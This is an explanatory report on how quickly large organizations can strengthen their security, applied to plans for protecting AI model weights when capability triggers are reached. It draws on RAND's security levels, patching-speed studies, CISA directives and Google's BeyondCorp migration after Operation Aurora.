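# How quickly large organizations can raise their security

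## What a security upgrade involves and what "harden on trigger" means

Under a harden-on-trigger plan, an organization raises its security when a stated event occurs, rather than beforehand. The trigger is the observation or decision that starts the plan. Some AI companies and policy writers favor this approach for advanced AI. A company would bring in much stronger protection against theft when its models reach a dangerous level of capability. Whether that can work depends mostly on how long a large organization takes to become much harder to break into. Waiting adds little risk if the work takes three months and capable thieves need a year to get organized. But if the work takes four years, the company will hold a dangerous model behind weak defenses for three years after those thieves are ready.

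Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, need protecting because anyone who copies them has the model. The American research organization RAND, in a 2024 study of how to protect weights, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a copy cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that such models process. Holden Karnofsky noted in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, that anyone with the weights may also be able to undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests.

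States have reasons to want these models, and some evidence suggests that they do. In a joint advisory of September 2026, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI reported that six Chinese firms had been harvesting the answers of American models since at least late 2024 to train their own models, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. This technique, called distillation, doesn't involve stealing weights, so its use is weak evidence of anyone's ability to break in. But it suggests that even an approximate copy is valuable, and the weights would provide an exact one.

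Strengthening a company against such a thief means improving its security posture, which is how well the whole organization can prevent, detect and survive attacks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes people and policies in its glossary definition of the term, alongside hardware and software. Security posture also depends on buildings and suppliers. RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, including unpatched software, bribery, tampered code from a supplier and armed break-in, and stressed that strength against one does not make up for weakness against another.

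### Restrictions, migrations and construction

A company can impose some protections the same day. It can disconnect a server from the internet, revoke a contractor's password, or reduce the number of employees who can access the model weights. These restrictions are quick because they only remove access, so nobody has to buy or invent anything, but the company loses whatever that access made possible. An AI company may lose its business, because customers reach its models over the internet and disconnecting the machines that hold the weights also shuts off the product. Even milder restrictions are contentious. Some experts RAND consulted insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unjustified or infeasible.

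Migrations are slower. In a migration, engineers move existing systems and users to a safer way of working, such as a new login method or a central store for every copy of the weights. They have to find each system, work out who depends on it, change it and repair what breaks, while the rest of the staff keep working. Most of this is retrofit, meaning security added to an organization that is already running. The pace depends on how many systems there are and, perhaps more, on how much they differ from one another. In almost every migration, unusual systems and users take a disproportionate share of the effort.

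Other protections do not exist until somebody builds or recruits them: guarded buildings, special-purpose hardware, background-checked staff, and a security team that has faced foreign intelligence services before. Money helps, but hardware still needs designing and testing, and experienced people are scarce. According to Constantin's *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (2026), OpenAI has reportedly recruited from the CIA. Hiring from an intelligence agency saves time because the agency has already trained its people, but an organization can hire only those who are willing to leave.

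A real upgrade mixes all of these. After a break-in, a company might revoke passwords on Monday, start a two-year migration the following month and order new buildings in the spring. It could truthfully describe any of the three in a press release as its response.

### When the clock starts and stops

Accurate accounts of how fast an organization improved its security can differ enormously because they measure different periods. The period can start when an intruder gets in, when somebody notices, or when managers decide to act. It can end at the first restriction, when most systems have the new protection, or when all of them do.

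A hypothetical company has 2,000 internal applications. An intruder enters in early January 2020. The security team notices in early November and spends two months tracing the intruder's footholds before doing anything visible. In early January 2021 the directors approve a new system of access checks for every application, and within a week the team has cut off remote access for outside contractors. By January 2022, the new checks cover 1,900 applications. The last 100 include a payroll program whose maker has gone bankrupt and some factory controllers that staff are afraid to restart. The company finishes adding these in January 2026.

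| Clock starts at | To the first restriction | To 95% of applications | To all applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion (January 2020) | about 1 year | 2 years | 6 years |
| Detection (November 2020) | about 2 months | 14 months | 5 years 2 months |
| Decision (January 2021) | 1 week | 1 year | 5 years |

A company's spokesman can say about the same upgrade that the company acted within a week, while its head of security can say that the project took a year and a critic can say that the vulnerability stayed open for six years.

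A harden-on-trigger plan works if the lead time is shorter than the warning time. The lead time runs from the decision to adopt a protection until it works across the systems it is meant to cover. In the example, that is five years, because the directors meant to cover everything. The warning time runs from the trigger until the company needs the stronger protection.

Counting an upgrade as finished when it reaches 95 percent of systems is fair for some purposes. An opportunistic attacker will move on from a company that has secured most of its systems, but a state that has chosen that company will look for the ones it missed. RAND gives the example of a company with otherwise comprehensive security that forgets one less secure copy of its weights, which the thief then takes. However, the systems that matter may be far fewer than 2,000. If the weights sit on a small number of machines and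 the company has protected every route to those machines, an old payroll program elsewhere is a much smaller worry. How much the last 5 percent matters therefore depends largely on whether the company can draw a tight boundary around its weights and whether it knows where all the copies are.

### Zero trust

The access checks in the example resemble the move to zero trust, the large migration that organizations most often attempt. A zero-trust system checks the user, device and permission for every request, including those from the internal network. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), the NIST publication that set out the standard definition, compares the alternative to an airport, where passengers pass one checkpoint and everyone in the boarding area is then trusted. An intruder who gets past the checkpoint of an old-fashioned office network can similarly move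 from a receptionist's computer to the company's most valuable files.

Suppose an engineer working from a hotel asks to open the company's source code. Her request goes to a gateway, the policy enforcement point, which cannot approve requests itself and passes hers to a decision system. There, the policy engine checks her identity and role, her location, the sensitivity of the source code, whether her laptop has current software and no known flaws, and whether the request fits her usual behavior. If the policy engine approves the request, a second component, the policy administrator, issues a credential for this session and signals the gateway to open the connection. The checks continue while she works, so the gateway can cut her off if her laptop shows signs of infection ten minutes later. Access to the payroll records or the weights would require a separate decision.

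The components are ordinary. NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture*, a 2025 guide, describes 19 working examples that the institute and 24 technology companies built from commercial products. They worked in a laboratory, starting from a clean environment that they had stocked themselves, so they already knew what was in it, whereas ordinary organizations often don't know what is in theirs. The obstacles listed in the guide include incomplete inventories of equipment and applications, job roles defined too loosely for a computer to enforce, and ignorance of which systems communicate with each other. Somebody has to define what counts as a proper request for each application before a policy engine can evaluate requests. For this reason, Rose and colleagues advised organizations to move step by step, and expected most of them to run old and new designs side by side.

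### RAND's five security levels

The usual scale for how hard an AI company is to break into comes from the RAND study. The study drew on interviews with about thirty experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the kind of attacker that a system can probably stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker the system should stop | Typical measures |
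|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and better hackers firing at random | Multifactor login; commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks of moderate effort | Storing weights only on servers; mandatory outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through software that resists copying; a program to catch insiders; two independent layers of security |
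| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; confidential computing; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for stored weights; protection equal to that for Top Secret intelligence; eight independent layers |

The SL4 measures include confidential computing and a limit on outgoing data. Confidential computing keeps data encrypted in a machine's memory while the processor works on it, so that even somebody who controls the machine cannot read the weights. The limit on outgoing data works because the weights are terabytes in size. At one megabyte a second, a thief would need 23 days to copy two terabytes, and would have to go unnoticed the whole time. RAND's experts argued heatedly over this limit. Some thought it extremely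 useful and easy to work with, while others thought it ineffective and ruinous to legitimate use.

SL4 and SL5 concern many of the same states but differ in how badly a state wants the weights. SL4 covers the kind of operation that a leading cyber power can mount more than a hundred times a year, and SL5 covers the few it prioritizes above all others. A company cannot determine what level it needs from its model alone, because the level also depends on a foreign government's priorities, which may change as models improve.

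The type of work also changes at higher security levels. SL1 and SL2 consist mostly of settings, standard products and good habits applied throughout the company. SL3 adds substantial migration work. RAND tied the first four levels to successive stages of a zero-trust maturity scale published by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, with SL3 requiring the second-highest stage and SL4 the highest. From SL4 upward, much of the work is building and hiring, because RAND no longer accepted software or general-purpose hardware as sufficient assurance at critical points. In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and warned that some of the work toward it might take years.

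The levels are a rough tool, and RAND described them as neither a standard nor a compliance regime. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, but their views on SL4 and SL5 ranged from the belief that the SL3 measures would stop anyone to the belief that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. A company that completes the SL4 list has therefore done what a group of well-informed people thought necessary, but this doesn't show that it can keep a state out.

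That caution applies to the latest news about the leading companies' security. On December 4, 2026, the *Financial Times*, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) says that Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, and that Reuters could not verify the report. Outsiders can misjudge a company by a level in either direction. If the placing is even roughly right, both companies still have the more expensive upgrades ahead of them.

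### If-then commitments

Most harden-on-trigger plans are based on the idea of an if-then commitment. In Karnofsky's formulation, a developer promises that if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and that the developer will delay deployment, development or both if needed to have them ready in time. Several leading AI companies, including Anthropic, published policies along these lines in 2023 and 2024.

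Karnofsky's main example of what he calls a tripwire is the ability to coach a malicious person without deep expertise to the point of having a substantial chance, say above 10 percent, of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. If a model can do that, the developer may offer it only in ways that reliably defeat attempts to extract such coaching, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to get the weights. A developer that cannot do this should neither deploy the model nor keep it. He adds that in practice this probably means pausing development when warning signs appear.

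Hardening on trigger lets a company put off heavy protection until the danger is real. RAND expected SL4 to require far greater sacrifices of productivity and convenience than the levels below it, and a company that made them for a harmless model would slow its own research needlessly. Waiting also gives some tools time to improve. Confidential computing for AI, for example, was not ready for production use in mid-2024. The commitment is also politically easy to accept, because people who expect dangerous models soon think it will bind soon, while people who expect them late or never think it will require little beyond running tests. Karnofsky also values it for planning, since a company that expects to reach the tripwire in a given number of years can work backward to what its security team needs now.

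That last argument supports if-then commitments, which don't require waiting. An if-then commitment sets a deadline by which protections must work but leaves open when the work begins, so a company could honor one by starting years early. A harden-on-trigger plan starts the work at the trigger, so it meets the deadline only if the protections are quick to install or the trigger comes well ahead of the danger. Karnofsky proposes a buffer, meaning that companies should act when tests suggest the capability is near rather than wait until it is plainly present. The buffer must also allow for errors in the tests, because a model may do better than its testers found once somebody prompts it more skillfully or gives it more tools. In that case the capability has arrived before the trigger, and part of the warning time is already gone.

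If the buffer proves too short, the remaining safeguard is the company's promise to delay. In principle, this promise makes the scheme safe at any speed of hardening, because late security then delays the company rather than exposing a dangerous model. But the promise is hard to keep when rivals are close behind, and Karnofsky himself did not expect voluntary commitments to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities in the long run. He also allowed for escape clauses that release a company when a competitor without such commitments is about to overtake it. Halting the launch of a dangerous model also does not make weights already on the company's disks any harder to steal, which is why the rule in his example forbids even storing such a model. A company that found the tripwire capability in a finished model and took that rule literally would have to delete the model.

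## How fast organizations patch known flaws

The smallest security upgrade is a patch, a corrected version of a program that its maker has already written and released. The organization doesn't have to design anything, and it rarely has to change how anyone works. Somebody finds the machines that run the old version, installs the new one and restarts them. Researchers can often tell from outside whether a machine has the fix, so they have timed patching across many thousands of organizations.

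Patching times give a rough minimum for the lead times of migrations and construction, which involve much more work. An organization that needs six weeks to install a finished fix everywhere is unlikely to rebuild its login system in less time. This minimum doesn't apply to restrictions such as unplugging a server, which is quicker than patching it.

### Heartbleed

On April 7, 2014, the maintainers of OpenSSL, free software that encrypts traffic for much of the web, announced a flaw soon named Heartbleed. A computer can check that a server is still connected by sending it a short message and stating the message's length, and the server sends the message back. The patch made servers check the stated length against the message's actual length. Without it, an attacker could send one word, claim it was 64 kilobytes long, and get back the word plus whatever lay next to it in the server's memory,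 which might include passwords or the private key that proves the site's identity.

For *The Matter of Heartbleed*, Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues began scanning servers two days after the flaw was announced. They sent each server an empty message with a stated length of zero. Repaired software ignores such a message, while vulnerable software replies with meaningless filler, so the team could identify vulnerable servers without reading anyone's memory. They regularly scanned the million most popular websites and, every eight hours, a new random 1 percent of public internet addresses. The team estimated that a bug in the scanner made 6.5 to 10.5 percent of vulnerable servers look safe, so the true counts were somewhat higher.

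The largest sites patched the flaw very fast. At least 44 of the 100 most popular had been vulnerable, and only five still were after 22 hours. By 48 hours, every site in the top 500 had the fix. Some had a head start. A Google employee had discovered the flaw, and Google patched its servers on March 21, more than two weeks before the public heard of it.

Farther down the list, patching began quickly but slowed sharply after about two weeks. Somewhere between 24 and 55 percent of the encrypted sites in the top million were vulnerable at the announcement. That share fell to 11.5 percent within two days and was still 3.1 percent on June 4. Among all encrypted web servers, the share fell from 6.0 to 1.9 percent over the same eight weeks. Ten networks, most of them belonging to hosting companies, held more than half of the vulnerable servers. When several of these networks patched in late April,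 the worldwide share fell from 4.6 to 2.6 percent in a day.

Some of the remaining owners didn't know their servers were vulnerable. Three weeks after the announcement, the team began writing to the operators of servers that were still vulnerable, in two waves so that the second could serve as a comparison group. Operators who got a message patched at a rate 47 percent higher than those not yet contacted. Other vulnerable machines were easy to overlook, including printers, security cameras and a sales system for pizza shops.

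Patching alone was not enough, because an attacker might already have copied a site's private key. Operators also had to create a new key and replace the certificate that vouches for it. Of the servers still vulnerable on April 9, 73 percent had the patch within a month. Only about 10 percent of the vulnerable popular sites had replaced their certificates by then, and 14 percent of those reused the old key, so the new certificate gave no protection if that key had been stolen. These figures leave out the quickest operators, who had finished before the first scan. Even so, most operators who patched during this famous emergency skipped a second step that was only slightly more work, which supports treating patching as a floor.

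### Survival curves

A single average describes patching speed poorly when an organization patches some machines quickly and others late or never. Suppose a company has 100 vulnerable machines. Its staff patch 60 in the first nine days and 30 more over the next six months, but never patch the last ten. The median time to patch, meaning the time by which half the machines are patched, is under nine days. It would be the same whether the other 40 machines took ten days or ten years. Nobody can calculate a mean, because ten machines have no patch date.

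Analysts measure patching speed with survival curves, a tool borrowed from medicine. A survival curve plots the share of patients still alive, or of flaws still open, against the time since diagnosis or detection. It typically falls steeply at first and then flattens into a long tail, whose height shows the share of flaws that stay open for a long time. The usual method of drawing the curve, the Kaplan-Meier estimate, also handles machines that stop appearing in scans before anyone knows whether they were patched. For each period, the analyst calculates the share of machines still under observation that stayed unpatched, then multiplies the shares together. If staff patch 40 of 100 machines in the first week, 60 percent remain unpatched. If ten of those 60 then stop appearing in scans and staff patch ten of the other 50 in the second week, 80 percent of the 50 remain unpatched, and the estimate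 is 0.6 × 0.8, or 48 percent. Counting the ten missing machines as patched would have given 40 percent.

Most of the recent measurements of patching speed use the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog, a public list kept by the American cybersecurity agency CISA. CISA adds a flaw only when a remedy exists and there is reliable evidence that attackers have used the flaw. Organizations have more reason to fix these flaws than any others, so patching times for them should be among their fastest.

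The 2026 edition of the Data Breach Investigations Report, an annual study by the telecommunications company Verizon, has the newest broad figures. The news site CyberScoop reported that the more than 13,000 organizations in the study fully fixed only 26 percent of listed flaws in 2025, down from 38 percent the year before. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. Since most flaws were not fully fixed, that median presumably covers only the fixes that organizations completed.

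*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) tracks how long known flaws stayed open, using more than a billion repair records supplied to Verizon by Qualys, a company that sells vulnerability scanning. Four weeks after CISA listed a flaw, 35 percent of the affected copies were still open, compared with 27 percent a year earlier. The share still open eventually levelled off at 9 percent, or about 47 million copies that nobody was on course to fix. But the median time from detecting a copy to closing it was nine days.

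A third set of figures shows much slower patching. The security-ratings company Bitsight scans the whole internet from outside, so its records include organizations that have never bought a scanner. *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024) uses Bitsight's records of more than a million organizations and reports a median patching time of 174 days for flaws in the catalog and 621 days for others.

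| Source | What the clock measures | Median for listed flaws | Unfinished work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbasi, Qualys data for 2025 | One copy of a flaw on one machine | 9 days | 35% open 28 days after listing; 9% in the long tail |
| CyberScoop, Verizon data for 2025 | A flaw until the organization has fixed it fully | 43 days | 74% of flaws not fully fixed |
| Edwards, Bitsight data to early 2024 | A flaw visible from the internet at one organization | 174 days | 60% not fixed by CISA's deadline |

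The three medians differ by a factor of nearly twenty, mostly because they measure different things. A company can fix its typical laptop in nine days and still need six weeks to reach the last one. The later date matters more against a determined state. A median also leaves out total exposure, which can be measured in machine-days by multiplying machines by days. For the Microsoft flaw Follina, Qualys' *Threat Research Report* (2026) counts 33,000 machine-days of exposure, 80 percent of which fell outside the burst of patching that managers' dashboards recorded.

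Abbasi repeats Verizon's suggestion that the data may be a first measurement of a "speed of light" for patching, a limit on any process that waits for people to sort the flaws, approve changes and schedule downtime. The nine-day median held steady while the number of listed copies in the records grew from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years. Organizations closed more copies than ever in 2025 and still fell behind. The limit is probably less firm than the name suggests, because the curve had improved in both of the previous two years. Part of the growth in copies must come from a catalog that almost never gets shorter, and part may come from Qualys scanning more machines. Qualys also sells automated patching, the remedy Abbasi recommends.

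### Averages and the best-run firms

A sample of a million organizations includes many small firms and neglected school networks, so its median is a poor guide to how fast a rich technology company patches. Edwards found that organizations with more employees fixed listed flaws faster, although they were also more likely to have one. Among organizations with 50,000 employees or more, about 85 percent had a listed flaw visible from the internet in 2023. Organizations also fixed flaws associated with ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, about 2.5 times faster than other listed flaws.

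Even strong programs leave 60 to 70 percent of listed copies open after seven days, according to CISO Platform, a site for security executives, citing Verizon's data. The top 500 websites fixed Heartbleed much faster, but that was one widely publicized flaw on public web servers, while the programs in Verizon's data were working through the whole list at once. A leading AI company could probably match the Heartbleed times for a small, well-mapped set of machines that hold its weights. These figures give no reason to think it could do so for every laptop, supplier connection and test server it owns.

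### Deadlines with the force of law

CISA created the catalog in November 2021 as part of *BOD 22-01*, a compulsory order to civilian federal agencies. The order gave agencies two weeks to fix most newly listed flaws and six months to fix those dating from before 2021. CISA could shorten these deadlines in an emergency and granted no waivers. An agency that couldn't repair a machine in time had to isolate it or take it off the network. SecurityWeek noted, however, that the order carried no penalty for agencies that missed the deadlines.

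CISA's own figures show a large improvement. *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000*, by Goldstein, Cardona and Beardsley, reports that by September 2023 the share of listed flaws that stayed exposed for 45 days or more had fallen by 72 percent at the agencies. It had fallen by 31 percent among state and local governments and infrastructure companies that volunteer for CISA's scans but don't have to follow the order. These volunteers are the nearest thing to a control group, though they differ from the agencies in money and staff, and CISA was assessing its own program. Goldstein, then a senior CISA official, testified that agencies' exposure through listed flaws reachable from the internet fell by 79 percent between fiscal years 2022 and 2023, as The Record reported. The catalog grew over the same period.

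Edwards found that federal agencies fixed 63 percent more listed flaws on time than other organizations did, an average difference of about 15 percentage points. Agencies met the one-week deadline for critical flaws 53.6 percent of the time, compared with 34.2 percent for other organizations. They were therefore late almost half the time on the most urgent flaws, even though they were under a binding order, fixes were available, and attackers were already using the flaws. Bitsight's data cover only internet-facing machines, which agencies have the most reason to fix first.

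Some of the late cases matter less than they seem to. Edwards points out that an organization may have a reason to keep an old system and may protect it in another way that a scanner can't detect. Other late cases are neglect. Nearly a decade after Heartbleed, Bitsight was still finding vulnerable servers. Their owners met CISA's deadline 0.44 percent of the time, because anyone who was going to install the patch had done so years before.

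### How soon attackers use a flaw

These patching times are risky because attackers can move quickly. Attackers never use most flaws, and when CISA issued the order, it said they had used under 4 percent of known ones. Of those, attackers had used 42 percent on the day of disclosure, half within two days and 75 percent within 28 days. Durumeric and colleagues found no sign of attacks using Heartbleed before its announcement, but recorded the first attempts less than 24 hours after it.

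Newer figures are worse. VPNCentral's *One billion KEV records show patching teams are working harder* reports that Google's M-Trends study for 2026 put the mean time to exploit a flaw at minus seven days, meaning that attackers began, on average, a week before the patch came out. A few flaws that attackers exploited in secret for months can lower that mean a lot, so some patches may still arrive before attacks begin. VPNCentral also cites a Qualys count of 52 flaws for which attackers had working tools. Organizations took longer to fix 88 percent of them than attackers took to start using them, and about half had no patch when the attacks started. Qualys picked those 52 because attackers had used them, so the odds are better for an ordinary flaw.

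The data on patching and attacks come from different samples and years, but the gap between defenders' and attackers' speed is too wide for that to matter much. By day 28, attackers have begun using three quarters of the flaws they will ever use, while more than a third of the vulnerable copies in the Qualys records are still unpatched. This gap is reflected in how attackers break in. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), software flaws overtook stolen passwords as the most common way into a network between November 2024 and October 2025, for the first time in the report's 19-year history.

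Faster patching can close only part of this gap. When attackers exploit a flaw before a fix exists, an organization depends on the other defenses it already has, and those take longer to upgrade.

### The flood of 2026

Verizon's figures stop before the largest change, which came during 2026, when AI systems began finding software flaws much faster than people had. In a thread quoted in *Cyber expert's ominous 'world is ending' answer on outages spooks Washington* (McAfee, 2026), the journalist Nicole Perlroth put the rate of discovery at three times the previous year's. She gave no source for the number in the thread, so it is best taken as a rough indication.

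Software makers felt the pressure first, because they have to read each report, decide whether the flaw is real and write the fix. *Security Stagflation*, an analysis from the nonprofit Center for Internet Security (CIS), describes how backlogs forced some programs that pay outsiders for reporting flaws to close, including the one for cURL, a widely used data-transfer tool, and HackerOne's Internet Bug Bounty. Organizations that use the software were already struggling before the increase reached them. The typical organization in Verizon's study had 16 listed flaws to fix in 2025, up from 11.

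CISA responded on June 10, 2026, by replacing its 2021 order with BOD 26-04, which tells agencies to treat fewer flaws as urgent but to fix those sooner. One reason CISA (2026) gave was that AI may further shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attack on the flaw it fixes. Agencies now rank each flaw by four criteria: whether the machine faces the internet, whether attackers have used the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it gives them. According to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*, agencies have three days to fix a flaw that meets all four criteria, and must also check whether attackers have already broken in. At one large agency that CISA studied, only 1 percent of flaws fell into the three-day group, and 60 percent could wait for the next routine upgrade.

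People who know the program disagree about whether three days is realistic. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, told reporters that agencies would meet the deadline and that CISA had avoided a 24-hour one so that they could, according to AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*. Beardsley, who ran the catalog before leaving CISA, expected three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubted that more than a hundred agencies could meet them. No results exist yet. CISA gave agencies 180 days to prepare, until December 7, 2026, and FedRAMP (2026), the program that approves cloud services for government use, set the same date for its suppliers. A harden-on-trigger plan that relies on emergency speed would need similar preparation before the trigger.

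Patching quickly also carries risks. Engineers normally try a patch on a few machines and wait for problems before installing it everywhere, and an organization in a hurry shortens that wait. CISA has long accepted that a patch can do more harm than the flaw it fixes. When that happens, CISA removes the flaw from the catalog until the maker repairs the patch. In *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported warnings from former security officials that pressure to fix flaws quickly raises the risk of downtime.

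That risk became a subject of public argument in November 2026, when failures within a single week interrupted Microsoft's email and office services, grounded flights across the United States, delayed banking and took down a classified internal network at the National Security Agency (NSA). Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press story, reported that the US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to the rush to patch flaws found by AI. The evidence that rushed patches caused the other failures is weaker. Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, relayed a report, based on anonymous sources, that bank executives had given members of Congress the same explanation. Microsoft said its outage did not stem from AI, and the government said it had no indication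 that the failures were linked or that attackers had caused them.

The NSA case is the most informative of these because the agency has more security expertise than almost any company and still broke an important network while installing fixes. An AI company rushing to improve its security would run the same risk, and probably a larger one, because it would be changing logins and network boundaries as well as installing patches. It might reasonably accept more breakage than a bank would, since its engineers could restore a failed service within hours or days but could not undo the theft of its model weights.

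## Google after Operation Aurora

In December 2009, Google discovered that hackers, apparently working for the Chinese government, had broken into its internal network. They had used a flaw in Internet Explorer that Microsoft had not yet patched, so installing patches faster would not have kept them out. Google spent more than a decade rebuilding its internal security, and its engineers described much of the work in detailed papers. These papers make Google's effort the best-documented case of a rich, skilled and motivated company trying to become much harder for a state to break into.

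### The intrusion

The attack became known as Operation Aurora. Literary Hub's *Unmasking the Hackers and Cyber Spies Who Breached Google*, an excerpt from a 2021 book by Nicole Perlroth, describes the first days. Employees in Google's Beijing office clicked on a link sent through an outside chat service, and the linked page used the browser flaw to install malware. The intruders then moved quickly from those machines to others across the company's network. An intern in California noticed them one Monday in mid-December. At first he assumed that another intern had set off one of Google's newly installed alarms, which went off constantly.

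Google responded quickly and on a very large scale. The whole security team knew about the attack by the next morning, and specialists from the security firm Mandiant arrived within days. About 250 employees were soon working on the investigation, and some of them slept on campus. Google co-founder Sergey Brin visited the investigators regularly. The company offered $100,000 signing bonuses to security engineers at competing companies and to people leaving intelligence agencies.

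On January 12, 2010, Google's *A new approach to China* disclosed that attackers had stolen intellectual property from Google and had also targeted at least twenty other large companies. Google believed a main aim was to read the email of Chinese human rights activists, and that the attackers had seen only limited information from two accounts. IEEE Spectrum's *Attack on Google In January Supposedly Targeted Critical Password System*, citing the *New York Times*, reported that the stolen material included the source code of Gaia, the password system for almost all of Google's web services. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Aurora*, the security company McAfee thought source code was the attackers' primary goal at the companies they hit. Source code is a useful comparison for model weights because a thief only has to copy either one, and the owner cannot make it secret again.

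### From 2009 to 2023

When Google announced the attack, it said it had already made "infrastructure and architectural improvements" but didn't describe them. A week later, an AFP story, *Google suspects hacking by China staff* (2010), cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that Google had cut off some of its roughly 700 employees in China from its internal network while it investigated whether any of them had helped the attackers. The *Journal*'s sources were anonymous, and Google said it was "business as usual" in China.

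Later in 2010, the *Financial Times* quoted unnamed employees as saying that Google was moving away from Microsoft's Windows. New staff could choose a Mac or a Linux computer, and a new Windows machine needed approval from the chief information officer, according to the trade site Dark Reading. Google neither confirmed nor denied this. The employees also mentioned an older directive to run the company on Google's own products, so the attack may only have sped up a change that was already coming. A purchasing rule like this can take effect in a day, but it doesn't replace the Windows machines already in use.

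The larger changes took much longer.

| Date | Step | Time since detection |
|---|---|---|
| January 2010 | First unspecified improvements; network access reportedly cut for some staff in China | 4 to 5 weeks |
| 2010 | Reported move away from Windows | Under 1 year |
| 2011 | Google concludes that it must rethink how staff reach internal systems | 1 to 2 years |
| December 2014 | First paper on the new design, BeyondCorp; migration well underway | 5 years |
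| Late 2015 | Most staff log in with physical security keys | 6 years |
| Early 2017 | Security keys compulsory for all staff | 7 years |
| 2020–2021 | Many of the remaining users of the old network move to a stopgap | 10 to 12 years |
| June 2023 | Some users still on the stopgap | 13½ years |

BeyondCorp is Google's version of zero trust, and it is unclear whether its timeline should start with the attack. *A New Approach to Enterprise Security*, a web page promoting the design, says that Google began the project in response to Aurora. *How Google adopted BeyondCorp* (Tishbi, Goel and McWilliams, 2019) dates the rethink to 2011 and does not name the attack. It lists security worries alongside practical ones: staff increasingly worked from home or on phones, contractors needed only a few systems, and some business software had moved to outside clouds. Both accounts may be right, but the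 practical motives matter for judging the pace. Because Google was also trying to make work more convenient, it had less reason to accept disruption than a company trying only to keep out spies.

### The inventory, the tiers and the proxy

Before the BeyondCorp project, a computer on Google's office network could reach internal servers directly. Staff elsewhere used a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted link that connects a distant computer to the office network as if it were in the building. *BeyondCorp* (Ward and Beyer, 2014), the first paper on the project, describes a plan to abolish this privileged network. An employee's access would depend on who she was and which computer she was using, and would be the same in a coffee shop as at headquarters.

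That requires a reliable list of the company's computers, but Google had several lists that did not match. A second paper, also titled *BeyondCorp*, by Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues (2016), describes how engineers merged more than 15 sources of data into one device inventory, which took in about three million changes a day. One system might identify a laptop by its company tag, another by its hard drive's serial number and a third by its network card's address. The engineers could not tell that the three records described the same laptop until a program running on it reported several of the numbers together. Typing errors made matching harder, as did repairs in which technicians moved parts between machines. Google gave each computer a stable identity by installing a certificate, a cryptographic credential issued only to machines in the inventory.

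A program called the Trust Inferer uses the inventory to assign each computer to a trust tier, and each application requires a minimum tier. A laptop that has missed some minor updates may drop to a middle tier and lose access to certain applications. One that lacks a critical patch may be limited to the services that repair it, and one that has been reported stolen loses all access.

The access proxy is the gateway that applies these rules to every request. NIST calls this kind of gateway a policy enforcement point. Google put the proxy in front of its internal applications, so staff could reach them only through it.

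Once the proxy was running, Google could change its defenses quickly. *BeyondCorp Part III* (Cittadini, Spear and colleagues, 2016) describes an emergency in which plugins that came with Google's Chrome browser had an unpatched flaw. Google wrote a rule that sent anyone with an outdated version of Chrome to a page of update instructions, and the rule was in force everywhere within 30 minutes. A company with a harden-on-trigger plan could count on that kind of speed only if it had built its proxy before the trigger.

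### Moving staff without stopping their work

*Migrating to BeyondCorp* (Peck, Beyer and colleagues, 2017) describes how Google's engineers built the new network in its final form alongside the old one and moved computers across in groups. They had considered closing the old network to one server or application at a time, but decided against it because the changes would have been hard to coordinate and could have broken people's tools without warning.

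Google's engineers began with the way computers join the network. Under a standard called 802.1x, a computer has to identify itself before a network switch connects it, and a central server assigns it to a network. Google's first rules for that server copied the existing arrangements. The engineers ran the server in an auditing mode, compared its decisions with the old ones, and began enforcing its decisions when few differences remained. After that, they could move a laptop from one network to the other by changing a rule.

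Meanwhile, applications moved behind the proxy in three stages. At first, each application was on the old network, and people outside the office could reach it only through the VPN. Next, they reached it through the proxy, while office staff still connected directly. Finally, everyone used the proxy.

The engineers also needed to know whose work would break. They sampled traffic from every network switch and installed a monitor on staff computers that compared each connection with the new network's rules. In logging mode, the monitor recorded forbidden traffic but let it through, and in enforcement mode it blocked that traffic. According to Ward and Beyer, a computer became a candidate to move once more than 99.9 percent of its traffic had complied with the rules for 30 consecutive days. If the share was above 99.99 percent, the monitor switched to enforcement mode, which the user could turn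 off if something important failed. After 30 successful days of enforcement, the computer was ready to move the next time it connected, so even one with a perfect record needed about two months.

This caution protected productivity, but new computers still started on the old network, and users who had not moved could adopt new tools that depended on it. After fixing the most common problems, Google reversed the rule and began moving everyone, one site at a time, with exceptions for jobs that needed applications that had not yet been fixed. It emailed staff a timeline and let them postpone the move if they had urgent work. The share of technical support requests caused by BeyondCorp fell from 0.8 percent at first to 0.3 percent by 2017.

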